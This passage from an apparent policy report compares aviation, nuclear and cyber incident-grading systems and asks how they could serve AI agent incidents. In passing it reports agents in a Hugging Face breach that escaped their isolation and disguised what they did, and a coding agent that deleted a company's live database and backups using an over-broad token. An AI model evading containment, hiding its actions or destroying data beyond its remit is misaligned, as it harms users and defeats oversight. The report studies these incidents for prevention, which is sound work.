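*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (European Parliament and Council, 2014) requires pilots in command, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and ground handlers, among others, to report certain occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They normally report to their own organisation, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority. The authority should therefore receive the report within about six days, compared with up to 44 days for a serious injury from a medical device in the US. If the organisation's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Anyone can also report other hazards voluntarily.

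Under the *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the 72-hour reporting period for automatically collected data does not start until the person responsible for analysing the data detects the occurrence. If nobody reads the data, the period never starts. A similar rule would have given OpenAI until about 15 August to report the Medicare breach, because its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company's logs from June would not have started the period by themselves.

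The regulation is also meant to protect people who report. It defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions in line with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. National databases may not hold names or addresses, and authorities may not use reports to assign blame. The preamble adds that nobody should use the exchanged information to set benchmarks for safety performance. Applied to AI, this principle is one way to keep developers that search their logs carefully from looking worse than their rivals. The drawback of these protections is that the public mostly sees totals. Safety authorities and investigators across the EU can search the central database, but publishing individual reports, even anonymously, is optional.

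### Sorting one near-collision

In April 2024 a pilot approaching runway 19 at Reagan airport got an alert from the plane's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). A helicopter that the pilot never saw was about 300 feet below and climbing slowly. As the plane passed over it, TCAS issued a vertical speed alert, and the pilot adjusted the descent and landed normally. Air traffic control had not mentioned the helicopter, "so we were unaware it was there", the pilot wrote. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) includes the account in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its investigation of the later collision.

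Under Annex 13, this was an incident rather than an accident, because nobody was hurt and the account mentions no damage. It was a serious incident if an investigator judged that a collision had been highly probable.

A separate taxonomy, CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017), sorts events by type into 36 categories, from bird strikes to fuel problems. The team that wrote it, CICTT, has members from North America, Europe and Japan. The April 2024 event belongs in the category MAC, which covers genuine TCAS alerts, lost separation, near-collisions and collisions in the air. If an investigator found that a controller's error had caused it, the event would also get the code ATM, for air traffic management. If the helicopter's crew had made a navigation error, NAV could also apply.

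Coders can therefore record several problems without choosing a main one, but anyone who adds up the categories will count some events more than once. The codes also don't record severity, so the January 2025 collision belongs in the same category, MAC, as a flight that landed without trouble.

The categories are part of a larger reporting system that includes ADREP, ICAO's taxonomy for coding occurrence reports, and ECCAIRS, the software all EU member states use to store those reports. Regulation 376/2014 requires authorities and companies to keep their reports in formats compatible with both.

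### Grading what could have happened

EU authorities must also grade each report under the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has applied since January 2021. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) states that the scheme addresses an occurrence's risk "and not its actual outcome". The grade combines the severity of the worst likely accident with how close the occurrence came to it. The scheme doesn't apply in Washington, but the April 2024 account is detailed enough to try the scheme on it.

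The grader first chooses the most likely type of accident, here an airborne collision, and estimates how many people could have died. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* uses the letter X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20–100, M for 2–19 and I for one. The pilot's account does not give the size of the plane, but X also covers an aircraft of any type in a heavily populated area, which arguably fits an approach to a Washington-area airport.

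The grader then works through eight barriers in order, looking for the one that stopped the accident. That barrier counts, as do any later ones that would still have been available, but earlier barriers do not because they had already failed.

| Barrier | Weight | April 2024 near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Not counted |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | Not counted |
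| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | Not counted |
| 4. People noticing the danger and acting | 2 | Not counted |
| 5. Warning systems, and action in response | 3 | Stopped the accident: 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain: 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain: 1 |
| 8. Low energy | 1 | Does not apply to airborne collisions |

The weights add up to 5, which the scheme converts to a barrier score of 3. The grade is therefore X3, in the yellow band for elevated risk. A plane with 20 to 100 seats, graded by its size alone, would get S3, which is also yellow.

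The scheme also gives every grade a numerical value, so that authorities can add up the risk from many events. The next table compares cases in which different things prevented the collision, and shows which actual accidents have the same value as each.

| What prevented the collision | Sum of weights | Grade and band | Value | Actual accident with the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controller's early warning | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4, elevated | 100 | None |
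| TCAS, with late recovery still possible | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3, elevated | 1,000 | Injuries that are not life-changing, or minor damage |
| TCAS, with late recovery no longer possible | 3 + 1 = 4 | X2, high | 10,000 | One death |
| A swerve at the last second | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1, high | 100,000 | 2 to 19 deaths |
| Nothing: the aircraft collide | 0 | X0, high | 1,000,000 | More than 100 deaths |

A large airliner's last-second escape from a collision thus counts as much as a crash that kills up to 19 people. This makes sense for deciding what to fix, because the next crew may not have time to swerve. It would make much less sense for measuring harm or setting compensation.

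The tenfold steps are open to the same objection as the CVSS formula. The regulation does not explain why a near-collision stopped by TCAS should count for exactly a thousandth of a collision, and a total could depend almost entirely on one or two events. The grade can also depend on a guess. Late recovery was not tested in April 2024 because TCAS had already worked, so the band is yellow if the grader assumes recovery would have succeeded and red if the grader assumes it would have failed. A barrier assumed to work counts as much as one known to remain, so readers need to see the grader's assumptions as well as the grade.

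*European Risk Classification Sheme* (Pelchen-Medwed, 2023), a set of slides by a safety risk manager at EASA, describes a second use for the scheme, which is to help investigators find serious incidents among large numbers of reports. They could start with the red and upper yellow grades, where sometimes only luck prevented an accident. The slides also suggest that investigators could regrade events themselves and that each country should agree in advance whose grade takes precedence. EASA evidently expects graders to differ, but neither the regulation nor the slides give a figure for inter-rater agreement.

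### NASA's confidential reports

The April 2024 account came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, set up the system with NASA in 1976. NASA administers it so that pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes without sending their names to the FAA. The NTSB explains that a federal rule also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement actions.

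Specialists first screen each report for hazards and alert the people who can deal with anything critical. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, code the result and add it to a public database that goes back to 1988. Separate programmes for airline pilots and controllers, known as ASAP and ATSAP, also protect reporters but keep their data much more private. Even the NTSB could obtain only general summaries of the programmes' reports on close calls near Reagan airport.

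Counts of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot show how often incidents occur, because they depend on who noticed something and chose to report it. The NTSB points out that pilots may not know how close another aircraft came, or may have had it in sight and seen no reason to report it. Reports could rise because flying became more dangerous, because a campaign encouraged reporting, or because one crew was unusually conscientious. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would not show which explanation was correct.

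### What the records held before the collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB then gathered each reporting system's existing records of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. The yearly averages for flight recorders and radar are converted from the NTSB's monthly figures or totals.

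| Source | Period | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS, voluntary reports from anyone in aviation | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| ATSAP, voluntary reports from controllers | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Mandatory reports from controllers | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| ASAP, voluntary reports from airline pilots | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Flight recorders: TCAS instructions to manoeuvre | 2021–2024 | 78 | 19.5 |
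| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

Not all of the 15,214 radar events were near-collisions. Radar does not show whether pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance by eye, which was common at Reagan. Even the 85 closest events, about one in every 11,100 commercial take-offs and landings, may include cases where pilots were doing this. These 85 events are not the same as the 85 in the pilots' reports. The table still shows how much the apparent size of the problem depends on the source. ASRS showed less than one close call a year, while the airline pilots' programme received more than one a month.

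Making reports mandatory did not solve this. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airspace over 11 years, but only 90 concerned close calls between planes and helicopters, fewer per year than pilots reported voluntarily. An FAA safety specialist told investigators that staff had failed to report several events, and described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. She would not speak until her retirement was final. Controllers at the airport, however, said they felt comfortable using their voluntary programme. The Army's voluntary near-miss system had no reports from the area.

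Automatic detection helped less than it could have because people still had to classify the results. An FAA system that scans radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. A manager acknowledged that reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible.

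From February 2020 to February 2025, planes near Reagan received 13.9 TCAS instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. This lower rate was falsely reassuring because TCAS does not issue these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and planes coming in to land passed over the helicopter route below that height. Although the denominator was sound, the numerator left out the most dangerous part of the approach. The jet's crew received a general traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but no instruction to climb or descend.

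### Reports that changed nothing

A working group at the airport's control tower warned the FAA about the danger, so the agency did not need better statistics to learn about it. After a near-collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, the group proposed moving or removing the helicopter route beside the runways. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the word for movements on the ground. That definition helped keep a warning off the chart, although a shared vocabulary should make hazards easier to describe.

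The route's design allowed a helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the river's east bank to pass only about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach to runway 33. Of 523 helicopter flights through that part of the route in the 13 months up to the collision, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The FAA had the radar data to discover this but did not use it for that purpose until after the collision.

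Information also failed to reach the people who could have acted on it. A helicopter without TCAS can trigger an alert in a plane's cockpit without the helicopter's pilot ever finding out. Most helicopter operators did not know how often this happened, and one changed its procedures once it learned. PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and its own flight data but had no access to the FAA's radar-based counts, and it did not identify a heightened risk.

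The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes and available data in the probable cause of the accident. It has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. Prompt notification matters for AI agents too. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, like the helicopter operators, could not learn from certain events because nobody had told them what happened.

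### What aviation gets right

The investigation shows the value of separating investigators from the regulator. The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA, which would be unlikely to write the same report about its own managers. No similar separation exists for the agent incidents of 2026, since METR relied on OpenAI's cooperation and Anthropic graded its own incidents. However, the NTSB can only make recommendations, so its independence does not guarantee results. For years it urged the FAA to extend its requirements for equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic, but the FAA declined in November 2024.

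Common categories also let investigators in one EU country search reports from another without first translating the local coding. Standardisation is far from complete. The letter A means that an accident was not likely at all in the European risk scheme, but the FAA uses it for the most critical near midair collisions and the US Army uses it for the most severe accidents. Records can also be incomplete. In the FAA's database of near midair collisions, the aircraft type is unknown or blank for 26 of the 60 aircraft involved in events near Reagan National Airport.

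The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* argues that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves data quality. It includes a category only for events that people commonly report or that are rare but important. This suggests starting with a short list of categories for AI agent incidents and adding to it as reports arrive, since nobody yet knows which failures will be common.

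### What agents lack

Aviation's system depends on features of flying that agents share only in part.

Flights share common phases, from taxiing to landing, and Annex 13 defines the period in which an event can count as an accident. An agent that writes code and one that buys supplies have few stages in common. Their tasks may also have no clear end, and the harm may appear weeks later. A report could record which tool the agent was using and what it was trying to do, but that would not make agent incidents as comparable as aviation incidents in the same phase of flight.

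Aviation authorities can also list the people who must report, because pilots, controllers and engineers hold licences or do defined jobs. But almost anyone can set up an AI agent, so a reporting duty modelled on the one for pilots would not have covered Jason Lemkin, the Replit user. It would be more practical to place the main duty on developers and large businesses that deploy agents, and to let everyone else report voluntarily.

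An agent's logs are something like a flight recorder. They can include written reasoning as well as actions, so investigators may learn more about an agent's purpose than they could learn about a pilot's from a flight recorder. But the logs have no common format, and agents can disguise what they did, as some did in the Hugging Face breach. Researchers have begun to adapt aviation's methods of cause analysis for agents, though these methods would be of limited use without a trustworthy record.

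The comparison with aviation holds best for manufacturers. A small number of companies supply the most capable models, much as a few companies build most airliners, so a fault in one model could show up in reports from thousands of users. But the tools and scaffolding around the model come from many more firms, and a developer may never hear about problems with a model that others run on their own computers. Having few developers also makes anonymity harder, because readers of an anonymous report about a new frontier model could easily identify the company that made it.

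The barrier method seems easier to transfer than the rest. The grader has to list the barriers and find the one that worked, but need not decide whether an employee who approves payments is part of the AI system. If a spending limit blocks the misdirected €40,000, the employee, the bank's checks and the chance of recovering the money still stand between the mistake and a lasting loss. If the bank clerk catches it instead, only the chance of recovery remains, so the event came much closer to causing harm.

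Aviation's weights would not suit agents, because its barriers are designed for crews who are not trying to defeat them. A pilot has no reason to evade a collision alert, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got around their isolation. If an agent is looking for a way past its limits, a barrier it has not yet reached may offer little protection. Several barriers could also fail together if they depend on the same password or monitoring model. A grader should therefore give full credit only to a barrier that demonstrably stopped the agent, and less to the barriers behind it.

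## The nuclear event scale and the US cyber incident score

Nuclear regulators, like aviation authorities, grade near misses by how much protection remained. Their seven-level scale can include events that released no radiation. The US government grades cyber incidents by combining the answers to eight questions into a score from 0 to 100. Unlike CVSS, which grades flaws, both systems grade events. They differ mostly because the nuclear scale is meant to inform the public, while the cyber score is used to decide which incidents get help first.

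### Seven levels and three criteria

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. After accidents in the 1980s drew international media attention, the agencies wanted a scale like those for earthquakes, so that people in different countries would hear about an event in the same terms. The rules below come from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

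| Level | Name | What can put an event there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Actual consequences |
| 6 | Serious accident | Actual consequences |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Actual consequences |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | Actual consequences or weakened protection |
| 2 | Incident | Actual consequences or weakened protection |
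| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened protection only |

Events with no safety significance are "below scale", or Level 0. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. The 1986 Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is rated Level 5. A single death from radiation is enough for Level 4.

National officials rate an event on up to three criteria:

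- **People and the environment.** For large releases, the level depends on how much radioactive material escaped, converted into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. For smaller events, it depends on the doses people received and how many people received them.
- **Barriers and controls inside the plant.** This applies only to sites with large amounts of radioactive material. It covers events such as a reactor core that melts while the containment building holds everything in.
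- **Defence in depth.** A plant has several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident. This criterion covers events in which some layers failed but others prevented any harm.

The final rating is the highest of the three, so a low rating on one criterion cannot offset a high rating on another.

The IAEA measures large releases by quantity because a successful evacuation can keep doses low even after a serious accident. A rating based on doses would understate what happened at the plant. The same problem arises with the false homicide tip, which did little harm because it was labeled as spam.

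### Grading an event that released nothing

Most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedures that hurt nobody. If the scale measured only consequences, all of these events would be at Level 0, from trivial faults to narrow escapes.

For a reactor that is shut down, the rater works out the worst consequences if every safety provision failed, then counts the independent layers of protection that remained and looks up a basic rating in a table. The rating can go up by one level if a single cause disabled several provisions, if procedures were inadequate or if the event exposed a poor safety culture. For a reactor in operation, the basic rating also depends on whether anything happened that required the safety provisions to work and, if not, how likely that was.

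Suppose two cooling pumps fail at a reactor that is shut down, and the event gets a basic rating of Level 1 based on the safety layers that remain. If investigators find that one maintenance error disabled both pumps, the rater can raise the event to Level 2, even though nobody received any radiation. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems and is rated Level 3, although no radioactive material escaped.

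INES rates failures of defence in depth at Level 3 at most, and uses Level 3 only where the worst case would have reached at least Level 5. It therefore never ranks a near miss alongside an accident, whereas Europe's aviation scheme can. The cap seems right for a public scale, because anyone who hears "Level 5" can be sure that something has already gone badly wrong.

Copying the method for AI agents would be hard. The amount of radioactive material on a site limits the harm an accident could do, and regulators can find out how much there is. The nearest equivalent for an agent is everything it can reach, which OpenAI misjudged before the Hugging Face breach. INES also excludes security events and deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation. That exclusion would be difficult to apply to agents, since the attack on Hugging Face was a break-in that no person had intended.

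### What Fukushima exposed

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant led to three main criticisms of INES.

A nuclear accident's rating can change weeks after the accident begins. Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident Level 4, then raised it to Level 5 on 18 March and to Level 7 on 12 April, a month after the tsunami that caused the accident. The IAEA recommends issuing a provisional rating when details are scarce, then a final one with an explanation of any difference. It expects the provisional rating to reflect only what has happened so far, even if a large release is still possible. This keeps speculation out of the rating, but if an accident is still getting worse, the first rating will probably be too low. People living near a plant also need to know what could happen next, which a provisional rating does not cover.

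The second criticism is that Fukushima shares Level 7 with Chernobyl, although Japanese regulators estimated in April 2011 that it had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 people at Chernobyl in 1986 and nobody at Fukushima. The IAEA's reasoning about evacuations explains why the difference in deaths did not lower Fukushima's grade, but it does not explain why the difference in releases did not. A tenfold difference is supposed to change the grade by a whole level, and the IAEA says that a key aim of the criteria was to separate less severe events clearly from Chernobyl. Level 7 has a minimum release but no maximum, so it cannot separate the largest accidents from each other. Publishing the estimated release next to the level would help more than adding a Level 8, which would eventually have the same problem.

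Third, the country where an event happens usually assigns the grade, and a high grade may embarrass it. On 15 March 2011, while Japan's rating was still Level 4, the head of France's nuclear regulator publicly put the accident at Level 6. The IAEA describes INES as a voluntary communication tool, not a formal reporting system, and warns against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries. Each rating form must show how the country reached its grade so that officials in other countries can question it, but the public cannot see the form.

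National rating is still more independent than self-rating by a company. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, does not require plant operators to classify events on INES, but it has committed to sending the IAEA a rating for any event at Level 2 or above, or of international public interest. No government body had a comparable role when Anthropic graded its own incidents.

When the IAEA reviewed a draft of a revised manual, it announced that the revision took account of Fukushima and added a chapter on public communication because press officers had found the scale difficult to use. In the same announcement, it still described countries as rating events on their own territory, so the third criticism still seems to apply.

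INES has a useful rule for events that involve two countries, such as a problem with a radioactive shipment. The country where actual consequences occurred is usually the best one to file the rating, or the country that sent the shipment if only the packaging or paperwork failed. By that rule, Australia would have rated the breach of its Medicare portal, using information it could request from the United States.

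### How the US score works

The National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) produces a rating much faster. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, a US federal agency has one hour to report after its main security team identifies an incident that may have compromised its information systems. CISA then has an hour to reply with a tracking number and a rating. The agency reports its best estimates and corrects them later.

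The rating depends on eight categories, and the victim supplies only some of the answers.

| Category | What it covers | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Effect on services, from none to loss of a critical one | Victim |
| Information impact | Kind of data or system affected | Victim |
| Recoverability | Whether recovery is possible, how predictable it is and what help it needs | Victim |
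| Location of observed activity | How deep in the network the activity was, from its outer edge to safety systems | Victim |
| Observed activity | What the attacker has done | Optional; based on the attack method, if known |
| Actor characterization | Type of attacker | CISA |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors depend on the victim | CISA |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim lost all service | CISA |

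This division of labour makes sense because a victim knows which of its services have stopped but may not know who else depends on them. For an agent incident, the developer would need to be a third source because it often holds the only record of what the agent was trying to do.

OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes the calculation as a weighted arithmetic mean. Each answer has a score and each category has a weight. If the answers score from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1, the formula is:

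Total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 8 × score 8)

The total determines a priority level. CISA defines each level in words, based on the threat to public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and, for most levels, public confidence. The numbers in the next table come from *machinetag.json*, a file that encodes the levels for software, and may not match CISA's thresholds.

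| Priority | Definition, shortened | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, stable government or lives | 100 |
| Severe | Significant impact likely | 90 |
| High | Demonstrable impact likely | 85 |
| Medium | Impact possible | 75 |
| Low | Impact unlikely | 50 |
| Baseline, minor | Impact highly unlikely | 25 |
| Baseline, negligible | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | 0 |

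### One intrusion, two priorities

Suppose a criminal group gets into a water company's office network and steals administrators' passwords, but the water supply is unaffected so far. The table scores this intrusion with two sets of weights, one emphasising damage already done and the other possible harm to the country. The weights and the scores for each answer are invented.

| Category | Answer | Score | Weight, present damage | Weight, possible harm |
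|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | No effect on services | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Information impact | Core passwords stolen | 90 | 15% | 25% |
| Recoverability | Predictable, with extra resources | 50 | 20% | 5% |
| Location | Systems that manage the office network | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| Observed activity | Intruder inside the network | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Actor | Criminal group | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Cross-sector dependency | High | 90 | 5% | 20% |
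| Potential impact | High | 90 | 5% | 25% |
| **Total** | | | **46.5** | **76.5** |

If the numbers in the file are the lowest scores for each level, the same facts put the intrusion at "baseline, minor" with the first set of weights and "medium" with the second. Equal weights would give 60, which is "low".

CISA's written definitions can be used to check the arithmetic. An intruder with a water company's main passwords could affect public health, so "medium" seems right and "highly unlikely" seems wrong. But if the definitions can override the total, they determine much of what the formula is supposed to determine.

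An average can also hide one very high score. If an attack shuts down a small town's emergency phone line and scores 100 for functional impact but 20 in each of the other seven categories, the total with equal weights is 30, or "baseline, minor". INES avoids this by taking the highest rating, but that rule would need changes to work here. The water company would score 90 for potential impact every time an employee opened a suspicious email, because that category describes the company, not the event. The rule works for INES because each of the three INES criteria already gives a complete rating for the event on the same scale.

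### What justifies the weights

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official online calculator, comes with example settings that US-CERT calls "notional". The government's own settings differ, and US-CERT recommends that organisations choose values that suit their needs. The security company LIFARS (2018) notes that the score is not absolute, because organisations prioritise different categories. Two organisations that use different weights can therefore both report a score of 60 for incidents that have little in common.

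CISA says it bases its weight for cross-sector dependency on government analysis of how critical industries depend on one another. It gives no such basis for the other weights in its guidelines. They could be policy choices, since a government may reasonably decide to protect the water supply before office email. In that case, the public should be able to see and debate them. If they are meant to predict which incidents will do the most damage, CISA could test them by scoring old incidents from their first reports and comparing the scores with what happened next.

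The weights matter because the resulting priority helps set the urgency of the response and, as OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification* explains, can affect reporting requirements. If an incident meets the criteria for "high", CISA suggests that the agency designate it a "major incident", which the agency must report to Congress within seven days. The agency makes the final decision, so it can reject a label that might embarrass it.

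The US score also handles incidents with multiple victims poorly. LIFARS found in 2018 that it did not account for simultaneous compromises and left them to human judgement. According to the OSCE, the US approach considers whether incidents are connected and how to combine them, but none of the score's eight categories records this.

### Separate grades for the public and for responders

INES and NCISS are poorly suited to each other's purposes. The IAEA says that nobody should use INES to choose emergency measures, and Fukushima's rating took a month to reach its final level. Responders can get an NCISS rating within an hour, but a newspaper reader would learn little from a score of 76.5 without knowing the weights.

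Britain uses two scales for cyber incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a six-level scale to direct its resources, and only the NCSC and law enforcement may assign the levels. In 2024, the NCSC identified 430 incidents that needed its support from 1,957 reports of attacks (IT Brew, 2025). The separate Cyber Monitoring Centre grades major events from 1 to 5 for the public, using factors such as the number of people affected and the financial cost. A group of experts assigns those grades, so neither the victim nor the agency handling the response has to grade the incident publicly.

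The British public scale also shows that a public grade can start from a calculation, as long as people see only a few levels. Conard (2024), in *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting*, goes further and proposes one score for each organisation that reports an incident and a combined score for the whole incident. That would suit a fault that spreads through many users of the same agent, provided that the combined score is a total, because an average would make a thousand small losses look no worse than one.

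## What AI incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on what journalists, researchers and companies choose to publish, whereas the officials who grade nuclear and cyber incidents get their facts from the operator or the victim. The databases hold thousands of records, and one already uses a language model to grade every incident's severity, but they contain little of what an investigator would need to know about an agent.

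### Four general databases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human curators, and includes public controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group news reports into events. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting reports itself. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, which a language model sorts and grades.

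The next table combines a comparison by Kumar and colleagues with counts from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The figure for the OECD's monitor is less reliable than the others because the only one available comes from Globaia, an undated website that catalogues AI failures.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
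| Source of reports | Public submissions, mostly press reports | Public sources, chosen by curators | News reports, grouped by software | The AI Incident Database |
| Unit counted | Incident, including near harm | Incident or controversy | Incident or hazard | Incident |
| Size | 1,505 on 17 June 2026 | 2,249 on 17 June 2026 | Over 14,000 | 1,600 |
| Harm fields | Optional taxonomies | Nine types of harm | Type of harm and who suffered it | 13 types of harm |
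| Severity field | Only in optional taxonomies | None listed | Yes, filled in by software | Five levels for each type of harm |
| Agent fields | System names, an "agentic" tag and an optional judgement of autonomy | System names and an "agentic" tag | None required | Autonomy, but only in a separate national security rating |

The sizes of AI incident databases are hard to compare. Globaia says the AI Incident Database has over 5,000 entries, but Globaia probably counted reports instead of incidents. When Paeth and colleagues described the database in 2024, it had more than 3,000 reports of about 750 incidents.

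The databases also record different events. Wang and colleagues searched for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six were in both. Duplicate names complicate searches for agents even within one database. The AI Incident Database identifies systems by name and has two names for the same thing, so a Chinese espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent appears on both its *AI agent systems* page and its *Agentic AI system* page.

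The OECD monitor's record *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) illustrates a more serious gap. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database and all the backups of a company that runs a platform for rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The record's AI-generated summary attributes this to a misinterpreted routine task. Wang and colleagues add that the agent used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also allowed it to destroy live data. The token matters more for prevention, because any other agent or employee who held it could have made the same mistake.

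### Sorting incidents by harm and by cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several optional taxonomies. The best known for harm comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or damaged property, can be observed directly. CSET therefore expects data on it to be more consistent than data on intangible harm, which includes biased treatment and violations of privacy, civil rights or democratic norms.

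To record a harm, an annotator has to identify an AI system, someone who was harmed, the harm itself and a link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a child who accidentally calls an expensive number while using a phone's AI assistant. The link is missing there because the assistant is not at fault. It is present when a hiring tool recommends candidates by name and this leads to discrimination, even if the tool is not the only cause. It would presumably also be present if an agent called the expensive number on its own initiative.

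CSET has changed how it records severity. An early edition of its taxonomy, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, had a single field for overall severity. Its levels included near harm, so the field combined how bad an event was with whether harm occurred. In a later edition, annotators assess a "tangible harm level" and, as the AI Incident Database's *csetv1 annotator 1* shows, answer separate questions about matters such as access to public services and violations of rights. The framework doesn't yet include a full severity scale, which is left to future versions.

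The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers the causes of incidents. An annotator records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), what technology it used (such as a type of neural network) and what technical fault led to the failure (such as training data that did not represent the people it was used on). The annotator marks each answer as "known" or "potential", which is sensible when the only evidence is a news article. In the PocketOS case, a cause such as "language model misread its instructions" might be accurate but would leave out the token.

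Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on methods can also become outdated. One designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other", and revising it would make old and new records harder to compare.

Both taxonomies require people to read each case. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024, annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 of more than 750 incidents, and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to 188. A count of harms based on either taxonomy would therefore cover only a minority of the database.

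### The MIT tracker's severity scale

The MIT tracker avoids this bottleneck by grading incidents with a language model, so it can also regrade every old incident whenever the criteria change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are adapted from CSET's categories: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

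*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model first summarised the reports about an incident and identified the harms. In a separate request, the model then graded those harms without seeing the original articles, because journalists' commentary had contributed to mistakes. It also wrote a short justification for each decision so that a person could check it.

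*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used criteria adapted from Mylius's scale. "Minor" harm means injuries without deaths, or a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million, so the misdirected €40,000 payment would be minor. A "severe" financial loss is $100 million to $10 billion.

The survey team raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because existing estimates suggested that current damage already exceeded the lower figure. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a severity level. The gap would be easy to close, but it shows why a scale's boundaries should be tested before people rely on it.

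The levels are meant to rank harms within a category, not across categories, so Mylius does not claim that level 3 for privacy is as bad as level 3 for physical harm. Incidents also get no overall grade, so a newspaper could not report that an incident was "a level 3" without choosing a category.

Most grades are at the bottom of the scale. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's data from 10 June 2026. Of 1,498 incidents, 1,166 were graded level 1 ("negligible") for direct financial harm and ten were graded level 5. The tracker uses "negligible" both for trivial harm and for no reported harm, so the figures don't show how many of the 1,166 incidents cost anyone money.

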